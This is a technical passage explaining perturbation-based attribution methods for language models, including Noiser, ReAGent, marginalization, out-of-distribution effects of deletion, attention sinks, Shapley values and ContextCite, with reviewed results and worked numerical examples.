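1. Draw a vector n of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each dimension of the embedding.
2. For each token, add k · n to its embedding, and use binary search to find the largest k that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged.
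3. Take the smallest of these values, k_min, which belongs to the most sensitive token.
4. Add k_min · n to each token's embedding in turn. The token's score is the resulting drop in the probability of the original prediction.

The method uses ten different noise vectors to make the results more consistent. The binary search assumes that the prediction changes only once as the noise grows, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

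Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested Noiser on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and compared it with nine other methods. They measured faithfulness as the logarithm of the ratio of a method's result to that of random scores, so zero means no better than chance. On short factual prompts, Noiser averaged 1.81, compared with 0.59 for the best other method. On prompts with a distracting sentence, it averaged 5.07, compared with 3.01 for occlusion, and on biographies it averaged 5.58, compared with 3.67. The 3.01 is doubtful because eight of the nine other methods have identical printed scores for the two Gemma models on the distracting-sentence task, which looks like a copying error.

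In a second test, however, occlusion did better than Noiser. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave another language model only the top-ranked half of the words in each factual prompt and asked it to complete the text. The model produced the original output for 51% of prompts with occlusion's ranking and 45% with Noiser's. The results may differ because the faithfulness measure blanks out random parts of embeddings, which resembles what Noiser does, whereas the second test keeps or drops whole words.

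The size of the noise mattered a great deal. On the factual prompts, k_min gave 1.81, while a randomly chosen k gave 1.21. But small noise is not necessarily natural. The altered embedding still belongs to no word, so Harbecke and Alt's objection applies here too. Noiser also doesn't measure what would happen without the word. With a little noise added, the embedding of "puppy" may still be much closer to "puppy" than to "kitten", so the output could depend entirely on the word and still barely change when the noise is added.

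### Replacing the word with another word

Replacing the removed word with a random word from the vocabulary keeps the other tokens in place and uses an ordinary embedding, but it usually turns the sentence into nonsense. The score also depends on which word is drawn, so a researcher has to average over several draws. Drawing a word with the same part of speech preserves more of the grammar, but the sentence can still be odd, as in "Paul adopted a invoice".

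A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ only in the feature under study. Replacing "puppy" with "kitten" keeps the sentence natural and makes the comparison precise, because the score measures the effect of one animal instead of the other. But the new word adds information of its own. In the museum example, deleting "The museum closes on Mondays" gave a score of 2.77. Changing "Mondays" to "Thursdays" might lower the probability of "Monday" to 0.01, for a score of 4.38. The additional 1.61 arises because the new sentence supports "Thursday". Someone also has to choose each pair by hand, which isn't practical for a long document.

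#### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, automate the choice with RoBERTa, a language model that fills gaps by reading the text on both sides. To explain one target token, their method works as follows:

1. Give every context token a random importance score.
2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa proposes.
3. Calculate Δp, the drop in the target's probability.
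4. Add log((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)) to the score of every replaced token, and subtract the same amount from every other token.
5. Keep only the top-ranked tokens and replace the rest with RoBERTa's proposals. If the target is among the model's three most likely next tokens, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

If the target's probability falls by 0.50 in one round, the score of every replaced token rises by 1.10 and the score of every other token falls by 1.10. One round isn't enough to tell which of the replaced tokens mattered. Over many rounds, the scores of the important tokens rise because replacing groups that contain them tends to cause larger drops. After the last round, a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

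The loop stops as soon as the top-ranked tokens are enough to recover the target, even if the scores have not settled, so Zhao and Shan average three runs with different random choices. For step 5, they describe a rule that keeps the top 30% of tokens, whereas Inseq's version keeps the top five by default.

The ReAGent paper tested its method on three GPT models and three OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The three tasks were prompts with a distracting sentence, questions about short stories, and biographies. The paper compared ReAGent with seven other methods on two measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the important tokens lose information. Sufficiency measures how well the output is preserved when those tokens keep most of their information. On both measures, a score of zero is no better than chance, and the Noiser experiments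 adopted the same scale.

When Zhao and Shan averaged the results over models or over tasks, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons, but its lead varied widely. On the prompts with a distracting sentence, it scored 5.40 for comprehensiveness, compared with 1.87 for Integrated Gradients in second place. On the biographies, it led LIME, which fits a simple model to the results of many perturbations, by only 1.98 to 1.91. The seven other methods didn't include plain leave-one-out or occlusion, so these results don't show that plausible words work better than deletion.

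A separate experiment compared RoBERTa's proposals with random words and with random words of the same part of speech. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the six models.

| Replacement | Steps before stopping | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's proposals | 108–364 | 2.27–7.49 | 0.81–2.36 |
| Same part of speech | 1,554–2,810 | 1.72–4.73 | 0.04–2.06 |
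| Random words | 3,126–4,878 | 3.95–9.43 | 0.88–1.95 |

Runs that used words proposed by RoBERTa took far fewer steps than runs that used random words, which averaged 4,878. Zhao and Shan give the limit as 3,000 steps in one place and 5,000 in another, but only 5,000 is consistent with that average. Because the average is so close to 5,000, many runs with random words must have reached the limit without meeting the stopping rule.

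The faithfulness results are less favourable to RoBERTa. Random words had higher comprehensiveness than RoBERTa's proposals on all six models and slightly higher sufficiency on four, although Zhao and Shan write that both alternatives to RoBERTa performed poorly. This doesn't establish that random words are better, because the runs that used them were also about 9 to 35 times as long and had more rounds to refine the scores. The experiment supports using RoBERTa to save computation, but not to get more faithful scores.

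### Averaging over the words that could fill the gap

Any single replacement makes the score depend on one word. Marginalization avoids this by averaging the target's probability over all the words that could stand in the gap, weighted by how likely each one is given the text on both sides. Let x be the original word, c the rest of the prompt, y the target, and v any word in the vocabulary. Then

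p(y | c) = Σ_v p(y, v | c) = Σ_v p(v | c) · p(y | v, c)

The first step holds because some word must be in the gap, so the probability of y is the sum of its joint probabilities with each possible word. The second step splits each joint probability with the chain rule. The score is

A = log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | c)

For the puppy example, suppose that only three words could fill the gap. The numbers are invented.

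| Word in the gap | Weight | Probability of "bark" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| puppy | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.450 |
| kitten | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| parrot | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.455 |

The average probability is 0.455, so the score is log(0.90 / 0.455), or 0.68. Computing the drop in log-probability for each word and then averaging the drops would instead give 2.25.

#### Weights from a second language model

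Harbecke and Alt introduced OLM (occlusion and language modelling), a version of this for text classifiers. They draw 100 replacements for each word from BERT, average the classifier's probability over them, and subtract the average from the original probability. They don't take logarithms, so scores lie between −1 and 1.

One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Of the seven methods they compared, only OLM and a variant of it gave "forced" a high score. Deleting the word leaves "familiar and thoroughly condescending", which is still clearly negative. OLM instead replaces the word with suggestions from BERT. With "warm" or "beautiful", the probability of a negative label fell below 0.001, but with others, such as "old" and "quiet", it stayed at about 1. The low score from deletion and the high score from OLM are both reasonable, because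 the review is still negative without "forced", but some of the words that could have been there would have made it positive.

An average can't show whether the replacements all had a moderate effect or split into two extremes like this. The variant, OLM-S, therefore measures their spread:

s = √( Σ_v p(v | c) · (p(y | v, c) − μ)² )

Here μ is the average probability. The original word does not affect s, so s measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position.

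On three classification tasks, OLM's average correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.60 with deletion scores and from 0.21 to 0.58 with unknown-word scores. Both correlations were lowest on the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where deleting a word can change the correct answer. These results show that the choice of replacement rule affects the scores, but they don't show which rule is best. Harbecke and Alt note that there is no general test for deciding this.

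Kim and colleagues developed a similar method, input marginalization, in the same year. They also take the weights from BERT, but they calculate the average directly instead of drawing samples. Averaging over the whole vocabulary would take more than 30,000 runs of the classifier for each position, so they keep only the candidates with a weight above 0.00001 and divide by the sum of the weights they kept.

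In the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with "not" lowers the positive probability to 0.457, but "not" has a weight of only 0.002. Replacing the comma with "a" leaves the probability at 0.977. The comma therefore gets a small score. The method also captures comparisons that deletion can miss. In another review, "bit" had a negative score for the prediction that the review was negative, because "a bit disappointing" is milder than likely alternatives such as "very disappointing".

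Kim and colleagues checked the scores against sentiment labels for individual words. Neutral words averaged 0.053 with marginalization and 0.175 with the padding token. In a second test, they replaced the highest-ranked words with samples from BERT and measured how quickly the prediction fell. Marginalization scored 0.497 (lower is better), the unknown-word token 0.517 and the padding token 0.528. The differences are small, and the test may favour marginalization because both replace words in the same way.

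To remove two words together, the method weights each pair of replacements by multiplying the weight of the first word by the weight of the second given the first. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives 900 million possible pairs, and a whole sentence has too many combinations to compute the sum exactly.

#### Weights from the model itself

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* applies marginalization to generated text without a second model. This takes an extra step because a causal model predicts each token only from the text before it, while the weights must also take account of the text after the gap. The paper obtains them with Bayes' rule. If a is the text before the gap and b is the rest of the prompt after it, the weight of candidate v is

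B(v) = p(v | a) · p(b | a, v) / Σ_u p(u | a) · p(b | a, u)

where u runs over the whole vocabulary. Every factor on the right is the probability of some text given what comes before it, which the model can supply. For example, take the sentence "The capital of ___ is Paris", and suppose that "France" and "Spain" each have a probability of 0.1 after "The capital of". If the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.9 after "France" and 0.001 after "Spain", the weights are 0.999 and 0.001, ignoring all other candidates.

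The average then uses these weights:

D = Σ_v B(v) · p(response | prompt with v in the gap)

The prompt stays the same length with every replacement. The score is the logarithm of the response's original probability divided by D. A negative score means the response is more likely, on average, with the other candidates than with the user's original token.

The sum covers the full vocabulary, which is 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, so a 40-token prompt would take about two million runs, compared with 41 for leave-one-out. The paper suggests using only the most probable candidates, as Kim and colleagues did, but leaves this for future work. It describes the score as free of parameters because a user has nothing to tune, though the score still depends on the decision to weight the candidates by the probabilities the model assigns them.

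The tests used seven short prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt began with the word "Passage", which the tokenizer split into "Pass" and "age". For a small Llama model, "age" had a negative score, and "entence" was one of the tokens with more weight. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" gave a more coherent answer, and so did replacing only the second token, which made the nonsense word "Passentence".

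The paper also compares its score with five other methods, including occlusion and ReAGent, on six of the models, using four measures of faithfulness. It reports that its score did better than the others or came close in most cases. The comparison used only seven prompts, so it is weak evidence that the extra computation is worthwhile.

#### Two scores for the same word

Replacing "puppy" with a random word might lower the probability of "bark" from 0.90 to 0.02. The score is then log(0.90 / 0.02), or 3.81, more than five times the 0.68 from marginalization.

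Much of the difference arises because marginalization includes the original word among the candidates. That word alone contributes its weight times the original probability, so the average can't be lower than this product, and the score can't be higher than −log(weight). For "puppy", with a weight of 0.5, the limit is 0.69, so a score of 0.68 is almost the maximum, even though it looks small. If the rest of the prompt had made "puppy" 99% certain, the limit would be 0.01, even if the model's answer depended entirely on that word.

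We can also see what the score measures by turning it around with Bayes' rule:

A = log p(x | c, y) − log p(x | c)

This is also how much knowing the output raises the log probability of the missing word. Knowing that the next word is "bark" raises the probability that the missing word was "puppy" from 0.5 to 0.989, and the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is again 0.68. Marginalization therefore measures the information that the word and the output share beyond what the rest of the prompt already provides.

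*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* found that, in most models, tokens with scores near zero were also easy to predict from the rest of the prompt. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had more exceptions, which the paper interprets as a sign of incomplete training. Part of the general pattern follows from the scoring formula, since a highly predictable token can't have a high score in any model.

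The random word's score of 3.81 has no such limit, but it depends on which word is drawn and includes any effect of the broken sentence. Replacing "puppy" with "kitten" would give 4.50, although "kitten" is the more natural word. The marginalized score also depends on the language model that supplies the weights. If another model gave "puppy" a weight of only 0.1 and divided the rest between "kitten" and "parrot", the average would be 0.099 and the score would rise to 2.21.

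The two numbers measure different things. The 0.68 better measures how much "puppy" added to a prompt that already hinted at it. To find out whether the model would have written "bark" about a different animal, a researcher should compare "puppy" with "kitten" or "parrot" directly, because the output can depend on a word even when that word is easy to guess.

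## When the altered text is unlike anything the model was trained on

Replacing "puppy" with "kitten" gives the model an ordinary sentence. Deletions, filler tokens and random words often give it a text that resembles nothing in its training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. The objection to scores from such inputs has three steps:

1. Removing a source can break the grammar or add a symbol that the model rarely or never met in training.
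2. Training never shaped the model's response to such a text, so the output may reflect the oddity of the text and not the missing information.
3. The drop in the target's probability therefore mixes two effects, and the score doesn't separate them.

Suppose a model continues "Maria was born in Lisbon, so her first language is" with "Portuguese". We can remove "Lisbon" in three ways. The numbers in this example are invented.

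| Start of the prompt | Probability of "Portuguese" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria was born in Lisbon, so" | 0.85 | |
| "Maria was born in, so" | 0.04 | 3.06 |
| An unknown-word token in place of "Lisbon" | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| "Maria was born abroad, so" | 0.12 | 1.96 |

The version with "abroad" is a normal sentence that names no city, so most of its score of 1.96 should come from losing the information in "Lisbon". Deletion gives a score 1.10 higher. The difference may come from the broken grammar, or from "abroad" hinting at a foreign language, which keeps "Portuguese" more likely. The unknown-word token gives the lowest score, perhaps only because the model's response to that token favours "Portuguese". An odd input can therefore make a source look either more or less important than it is.

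### What a score on an odd input depends on

Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a model does worse on altered text unlike its training data, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) call this argument too weak. They argue that the cause is clear for a single trained model, because replacing part of the input changed the prediction, and that a model also trained on the altered text would be a different model.

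Their own argument starts from readers' assumption that a score reflects what the model learned from data about a word's value as evidence. If the training data contained nothing like the altered text, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random starting values of the weights and the designer's choice of settings.

For example, suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then scores each word by replacing it with the mask token. Every altered input is now the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training. If the classifier gives "awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative and happens to give the mask token 0.90, "awful" scores 0.08. Another random start might give the mask token 0.10, and "awful" would score 0.88, although both classifiers treat real words identically. (The probabilities are invented, but the example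 is from Hase and colleagues.)

This argument matters less to an engineer who wants to know how one particular model behaves, including its quirks. Random starting values also affect predictions on ordinary text, so ordinary and broken text differ only in degree here. But a quirk that appears only on broken text is weak evidence of how the model handles normal prompts, which are usually what the engineer cares about.

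#### Comparing replacement rules

To find out which replacement rules reduce accuracy the most, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and task. The tasks were judging whether film-review sentences were positive (the SST-2 dataset) and how two sentences relate logically (SNLI). The researchers then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens under every rule, so any gap in accuracy came from the rule.

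Blocked attention and the mask token did best. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate than the mask token. With RoBERTa on the same task, deletion was up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocked attention. Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best rule.

The last result is hard to interpret. When most of a sentence is missing, filling the gaps with plausible words can produce a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. A classifier that labels the new sentence correctly is still marked wrong, because it is scored against the original label, so low accuracy doesn't show that the text was unnatural. The good result for the mask token may also be specific to these models, which learned to fill masked gaps before they learned either task.

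#### Training on altered inputs

To address this problem, Hase and colleagues trained models on altered texts as well as the originals. For every training text, they added a copy with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and kept the original label. Models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more robust to removals, and the gaps between replacement rules almost disappeared. On normal test data, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

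However, the resulting scores describe the retrained model. Zhao and Shan make this criticism of an earlier method for text generators, which fine-tunes the model to accept blank positions. They add that such fine-tuning is too expensive for large models. Retraining therefore doesn't help someone who wants to explain an answer from a model already in use.

### Confident predictions from nonsense

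A model's prediction can also stay the same when a text stops making sense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, recalculating the importance of the remaining words each time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. After the procedure cut the question to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

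This was typical. Questions about passages and questions about images both shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People who saw only the shortened questions did much worse than the models. On the passages, people's scores fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. Feng and colleagues attribute the models' confidence to their training, which never taught them to be unsure about nonsense.

In another example, a passage says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without "Broncos", nobody can tell which team the question means, but the model stayed about as confident in the correct answer, so leave-one-out would give "Broncos" a score near zero. Feng and colleagues think the model really did neglect the word, so they don't count this as a failure of leave-one-out.

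That conclusion needs another test, because the model might use "Broncos" when the word is present and guess confidently when it's missing. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers", the other team, would show whether the name affects the answer. If the model switches to the Panthers' practice ground, it was using the team's name, and if it still gives the Broncos' ground, it was ignoring the name.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned their models to be as uncertain as possible on the shortened inputs. Afterwards, the shortening procedure left an average of 5.0 words of each question about a passage instead of 2.3, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Hase and colleagues did almost the opposite, training their models to give the original label even when most of the text was missing. Removing the same words would probably lower the output probability more after Feng and colleagues' training.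 Training on altered inputs therefore makes the model's response to them less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide what that response should be.

### Models that generate text

These experiments used models built for particular tasks. Most text generators have no trained mask token, so they can't use one of the two best rules in Hase and colleagues' comparison in the same form. Some researchers insert a mask token anyway. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token, on the grounds that this cancels the word's meaning without creating an out-of-distribution input.

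Measurements on a small generative model contradict that assumption. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) calculated how improbable 200 ordinary film-review sentences were under Gemma-2b and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceeded. They then replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens and counted how many altered sentences exceeded it. They tested one version instruction-tuned to follow general requests and another fine-tuned to classify these reviews. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which tokens to replace.

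| Replacement | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Blocked attention | 63–81% | 0% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Words written by another language model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

Blocked attention and the mask token are the best rules for BERT but look poor for the instruction-tuned Gemma, although the two studies measured different things. A single token to which the model assigns a near-zero probability can push a short sentence over the threshold. This shows that the text is unusual, but not that the next prediction is distorted.

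The low figures for the fine-tuned model are not very reassuring either, because the altered sentences were just as strange as before. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning on one task weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect such changes.

#### The share of the text that is missing

Removing half of a short sentence is much harsher than removing one sentence from a long document. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report that the distortion grows with the share of the input that is missing. They measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on ordinary and on altered inputs:

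B = Σ_c q′(c) log( q′(c) / q(c) )

Here q(c) is the share of ordinary inputs for which the model predicts class c, and q′(c) is the same share for altered inputs. Suppose a model chooses each of four exam answers 25% of the time. If replacing half the words makes it choose answer A 55% of the time and each of the others 15%, B is 0.20.

A shift like this isn't always a distortion, since "healthy" may be a sensible guess when a text leaves out the patient's symptoms. That explanation doesn't apply to Sridhar and colleagues' clearest example, in which a classifier switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of a brain scan and left the tumour visible.

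Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's output and leave the model itself unchanged. They multiply the vector of logits by a matrix and add a constant vector, both fitted so that predictions on altered inputs match those on the originals. They tested this on images, tables and medical exam questions. For the exam questions, they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and replaced the removed words with a made-up string. They found that the correction consistently reduced the bias.

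The correction has 20 parameters when there are four possible answers, but it would have about 2.5 billion for GPT-2's full vocabulary, more than GPT-2 itself has. Sridhar and colleagues suggest simpler matrices when there are many classes, but their tests of language models used multiple-choice questions.

### Removing the first token

In models that generate text, the first token often has a role unrelated to its meaning. Many attention heads place most of their weight on it when no other token is useful, a pattern known as an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model went to the start-of-text token. They argue that the sink limits how much information mixes between tokens. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" affected the network's internal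 states much more when the start token was missing.

Removing the start token can therefore change the scores of all the other tokens. The damage depends on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters. When the start token had always come first in training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. When the start token had not always come first in training, removing it made almost no difference.

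Larger released models are affected much less. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the start token from texts of up to 64 tokens in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* The loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.22 to 3.32 for Llama-3.2-1B. In both Llama models, the attention sink formed again on the new first token within two layers. In Mistral-7B, the share of heads that relied on the sink fell from 87% to 2%, yet the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39.

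These averages suggest that losing the first token rarely causes severe damage in current models, but they are large enough to affect small scores. A change of 0.13 per token is larger than the effect of the café sentence in the museum example, which scored −0.10. The simplest precaution is to keep the start token in every run. Some model families, including Qwen and Pythia, don't add one, so the first word of the prompt takes its place. That word's score may then include both the effect of losing the word and the effect of moving the sink.

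### What natural replacements add

Filling each gap with words that fit avoids broken text, but it can also restore some of the information that the deletion was meant to remove, because words that fit have to agree with the rest of the text.

Researchers debated this problem for tables of data before they applied it to prompts. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of calculating a model's average output when only some of its inputs are known:

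- Conditional removal fills in the missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones.
- Interventional removal fills them in without regard to the known ones.

Replacing a word with plausible words from BERT is the conditional approach, and replacing it with random words from the vocabulary is the interventional one. The difference is easiest to see with a word that the model ignores.

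#### A word the model ignores

Suppose a prompt names a city and a country, and a model predicts whether a price is in euros. The model uses only the country, and gives "euros" a probability of 0.90 for France and 0.10 for Japan. Half of all texts say "Lyon, France" and the other half say "Osaka, Japan". We want to explain the prediction for "Lyon, France".

| Known words | Conditional | Interventional |
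|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Lyon" only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "France" only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With conditional removal, "Lyon" alone is enough to fill in "France", so adding "Lyon" first raises the probability by 0.40, while adding it second does not change it. Averaged over both orders, "Lyon" and "France" each get 0.20. With interventional removal, "Lyon" gets zero in either order and "France" gets the whole 0.40.

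When "France" alone is removed, "Lyon" ensures that it is filled back in, just as the rest of a prompt can make "puppy" certain. "France" therefore scores zero, even though it is the only word the model uses. Interventional removal avoids this problem, but it requires testing the model on "Lyon, Japan", a combination that never occurs.

#### The model or the data

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained a linear model on records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The model didn't use body mass index, which correlates with waist circumference. Conditional scores still assigned body mass index some credit, while interventional scores assigned it none.

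Neither approach has won general acceptance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, describes this choice as often the most consequential in Shapley-based methods. It cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend interventional removal for almost every purpose because the conditional version treats correlation as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland argue for the conditional version in risk management, because impossible inputs can produce implausibly large scores for correlated features.

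Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and conditional rankings should depend on the question. In one test, changing the features that ranked highest for each loan applicant reduced the predicted risk of default far more when the rankings were interventional than when they were conditional. In another, conditional rankings identified more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug, because they spread credit to genes that the model didn't use when it relied on correlated ones instead.

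Attribution in language models is usually meant to identify what a particular model used, which favours interventional removal. But Chen and colleagues' tests used linear models, which apply the same formula to possible and impossible inputs. A language model may behave quite differently on "Lyon, Japan" than on any normal text, so interventional removal has a drawback for language models that these tests could not detect.

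### Checking scores for this problem

No replacement rule both removes all of a word's information and leaves the text natural, but researchers can use several checks to judge how far to trust a score.

The first is to repeat the measurement with different replacement rules, including at least one that leaves a natural sentence. In the example about Maria, the three scores for "Lisbon" were 3.06, 1.04 and 1.96. All three are positive, meaning "Lisbon" made "Portuguese" more likely, but they vary too much to establish the size of the effect. If the sign or the ranking of the main sources changes between rules, the result depends on the rule.

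Another is to remove neutral text of the same length from a similar position. Suppose the museum prompt also contained ten irrelevant sentences, and deleting each one gave scores between −0.12 and 0.25. The score of 2.77 for "The museum closes on Mondays" is far outside that range, but the score of 0.29 for the sentence about cleaning is barely above it. For single words, the control should damage the grammar in the same way. If the prompt began "Maria, who owns a bicycle, was born in Lisbon", deleting "bicycle" would be a fair comparison for deleting "Lisbon".

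It also helps to report the probability the model assigns to the altered text, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did. The best measure is the average log-probability per token, taken over the tokens after the gap and excluding any filler token, whose low probability would otherwise dominate the average. If the average is far below that of ordinary prompts of the same kind, the attribution score may partly reflect the broken text.

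Removing useful information also makes later text harder to predict, so a low average doesn't prove there is a problem. If the prompt later mentions the river Tagus, for example, that name becomes less likely without "Lisbon", even if the replacement reads naturally. The average is most useful for deciding which removals to repeat with a hand-written substitute.

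## Sources that duplicate or depend on one another

Removing one source at a time can give misleading scores even when every altered text reads naturally, because a source's effect often depends on what else is in the context. Two invented examples illustrate errors in opposite directions. In the first, a prompt contains two news reports that both say a bridge opened in March, and the model answers "March". In the second, one sentence says a key is in the blue box, another says the blue box is in the attic, and the model gives the key's location as "attic".

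| Sources present | Probability of "March" | Probability of "attic" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| First only | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing either news report lowers the probability of "March" from 0.95 to 0.94, which gives a leave-one-out score of log(0.95 / 0.94), or 0.01. Someone who trusted these scores might delete both reports, and the probability would fall to 0.05. The score for removing both is log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, about 140 times the sum of their individual scores.

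The key example has the opposite problem. Each sentence is useless without the other, so removing either one gives a score of 2.89. Removing both also lowers the log-probability by 2.89, so the two scores add up to twice the total effect.

Sentences can also depend on one another for their meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie, so the deletion also changes the meaning of the last sentence.

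The interaction between two sources A and B measures how far their joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects:

I = log p(both) − log p(A only) − log p(B only) + log p(neither)

The interaction is −2.92 for the bridge and 2.89 for the key. Duplicates have a negative interaction because the second adds little to the first, while sources that depend on each other have a positive one. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 groups of three, so measuring every interaction soon becomes impractical. Researchers either average over many combinations or assume that only a few interactions matter.

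### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a source's marginal effect averaged over all the orders in which someone could add the sources to an empty context. For source i it is

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of sources, and S runs over every subset of the sources that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the target's log-probability when the context contains only the sources in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the sources in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

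In the bridge example, half of the orders add a given report first, which raises the log-probability by 2.93. The other half add it second, which raises the log-probability by 0.01, so the report's Shapley value is the average, 1.47. In the key example, a sentence contributes nothing when it comes first and 2.89 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.45.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses this method to divide the value of a summary among the documents behind it. The Shapley value is the only rule that has four properties:

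- Efficiency: the values add up to the total effect of all the sources.
- Symmetry: sources that contribute equally to every subset get equal values.
- Null source: a source that never changes the result gets zero.
- Additivity: if the quantity to explain is a sum, the values for its parts add up too. For log-probabilities, this means that a source's values for the individual target tokens add up to its value for the whole target.

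These properties correct the totals in both examples, but the resulting values, 1.47 and 1.45, don't show that deleting one news report is harmless while deleting one sentence about the key ruins the answer. Each source's credit also shrinks as the number of copies grows. If ten reports gave the month, each would get about 0.29, and an unrelated sentence with an effect of 0.5 would rank above them all.

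*MaxShapley* (2025) accounts for overlap between sources in search engines that write answers from retrieved sources. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources is the sum of the highest ratings for each point, so a second source with the same fact adds nothing to the group's value. For example, if an answer has one key point and two sources are both rated 0.9 for it, each source gets a Shapley value of 0.45. The method computes exact Shapley values efficiently. Its ratings measure how well sources support the answer, not how much they influence the model's output probability, so it is closer to corroborative attribution.

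#### Estimating Shapley values from samples

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the target's log-probability for all 2^n subsets of the n sources, which takes about a million runs for 20 sources. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates the Shapley values of retrieved documents for each generated token and finds exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents.

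The usual alternative is to sample random orders. The software starts with an empty context, adds the sources one by one in the sampled order, and re-scores the target after each addition. Each change in log-probability is a sample of the marginal effect of the source just added, so one order gives a sample for every source. All orders share the runs on the empty and full contexts, so m orders of n sources need m(n − 1) + 2 runs. For 98 sources and 100 orders, that is 9,702 runs.

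Interactions also make the estimates noisy. In the bridge example, every sample is either 2.93 or 0.01, with a standard deviation of 1.46. After 100 orders, the standard error is about 0.15, a tenth of the estimated value. Reducing it to a hundredth of that value would take 10,000 orders. Sampling works better for sources whose effects barely depend on the others, but leave-one-out is adequate for those.

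### Fitting a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a simple formula that predicts the target's probability based on which sources are present. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 for classifiers. It switches off random groups of features, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear formula to the results. Each feature's weight in the formula is its score. LIME gives more influence to runs whose inputs resemble the original, so the scores describe the classifier's behaviour near that input.

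Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), uses the same procedure to estimate Shapley values. It weights each run by

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of sources present and C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten sources, a run that lacks one source has a weight of 0.1, 70 times the weight of a run that lacks five. A run that keeps only one source also has a weight of 0.1, because Shapley values depend as much on nearly empty contexts as on nearly full ones.

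#### ContextCite step by step

ContextCite adapts surrogate models to generated text:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random subset by keeping each source with probability 1/2.
3. Delete the other sources and re-score the original response, or the chosen statement within it.
4. Convert the probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of subsets, such as 32.
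6. Fit a sparse linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. Its weights are the attribution scores.

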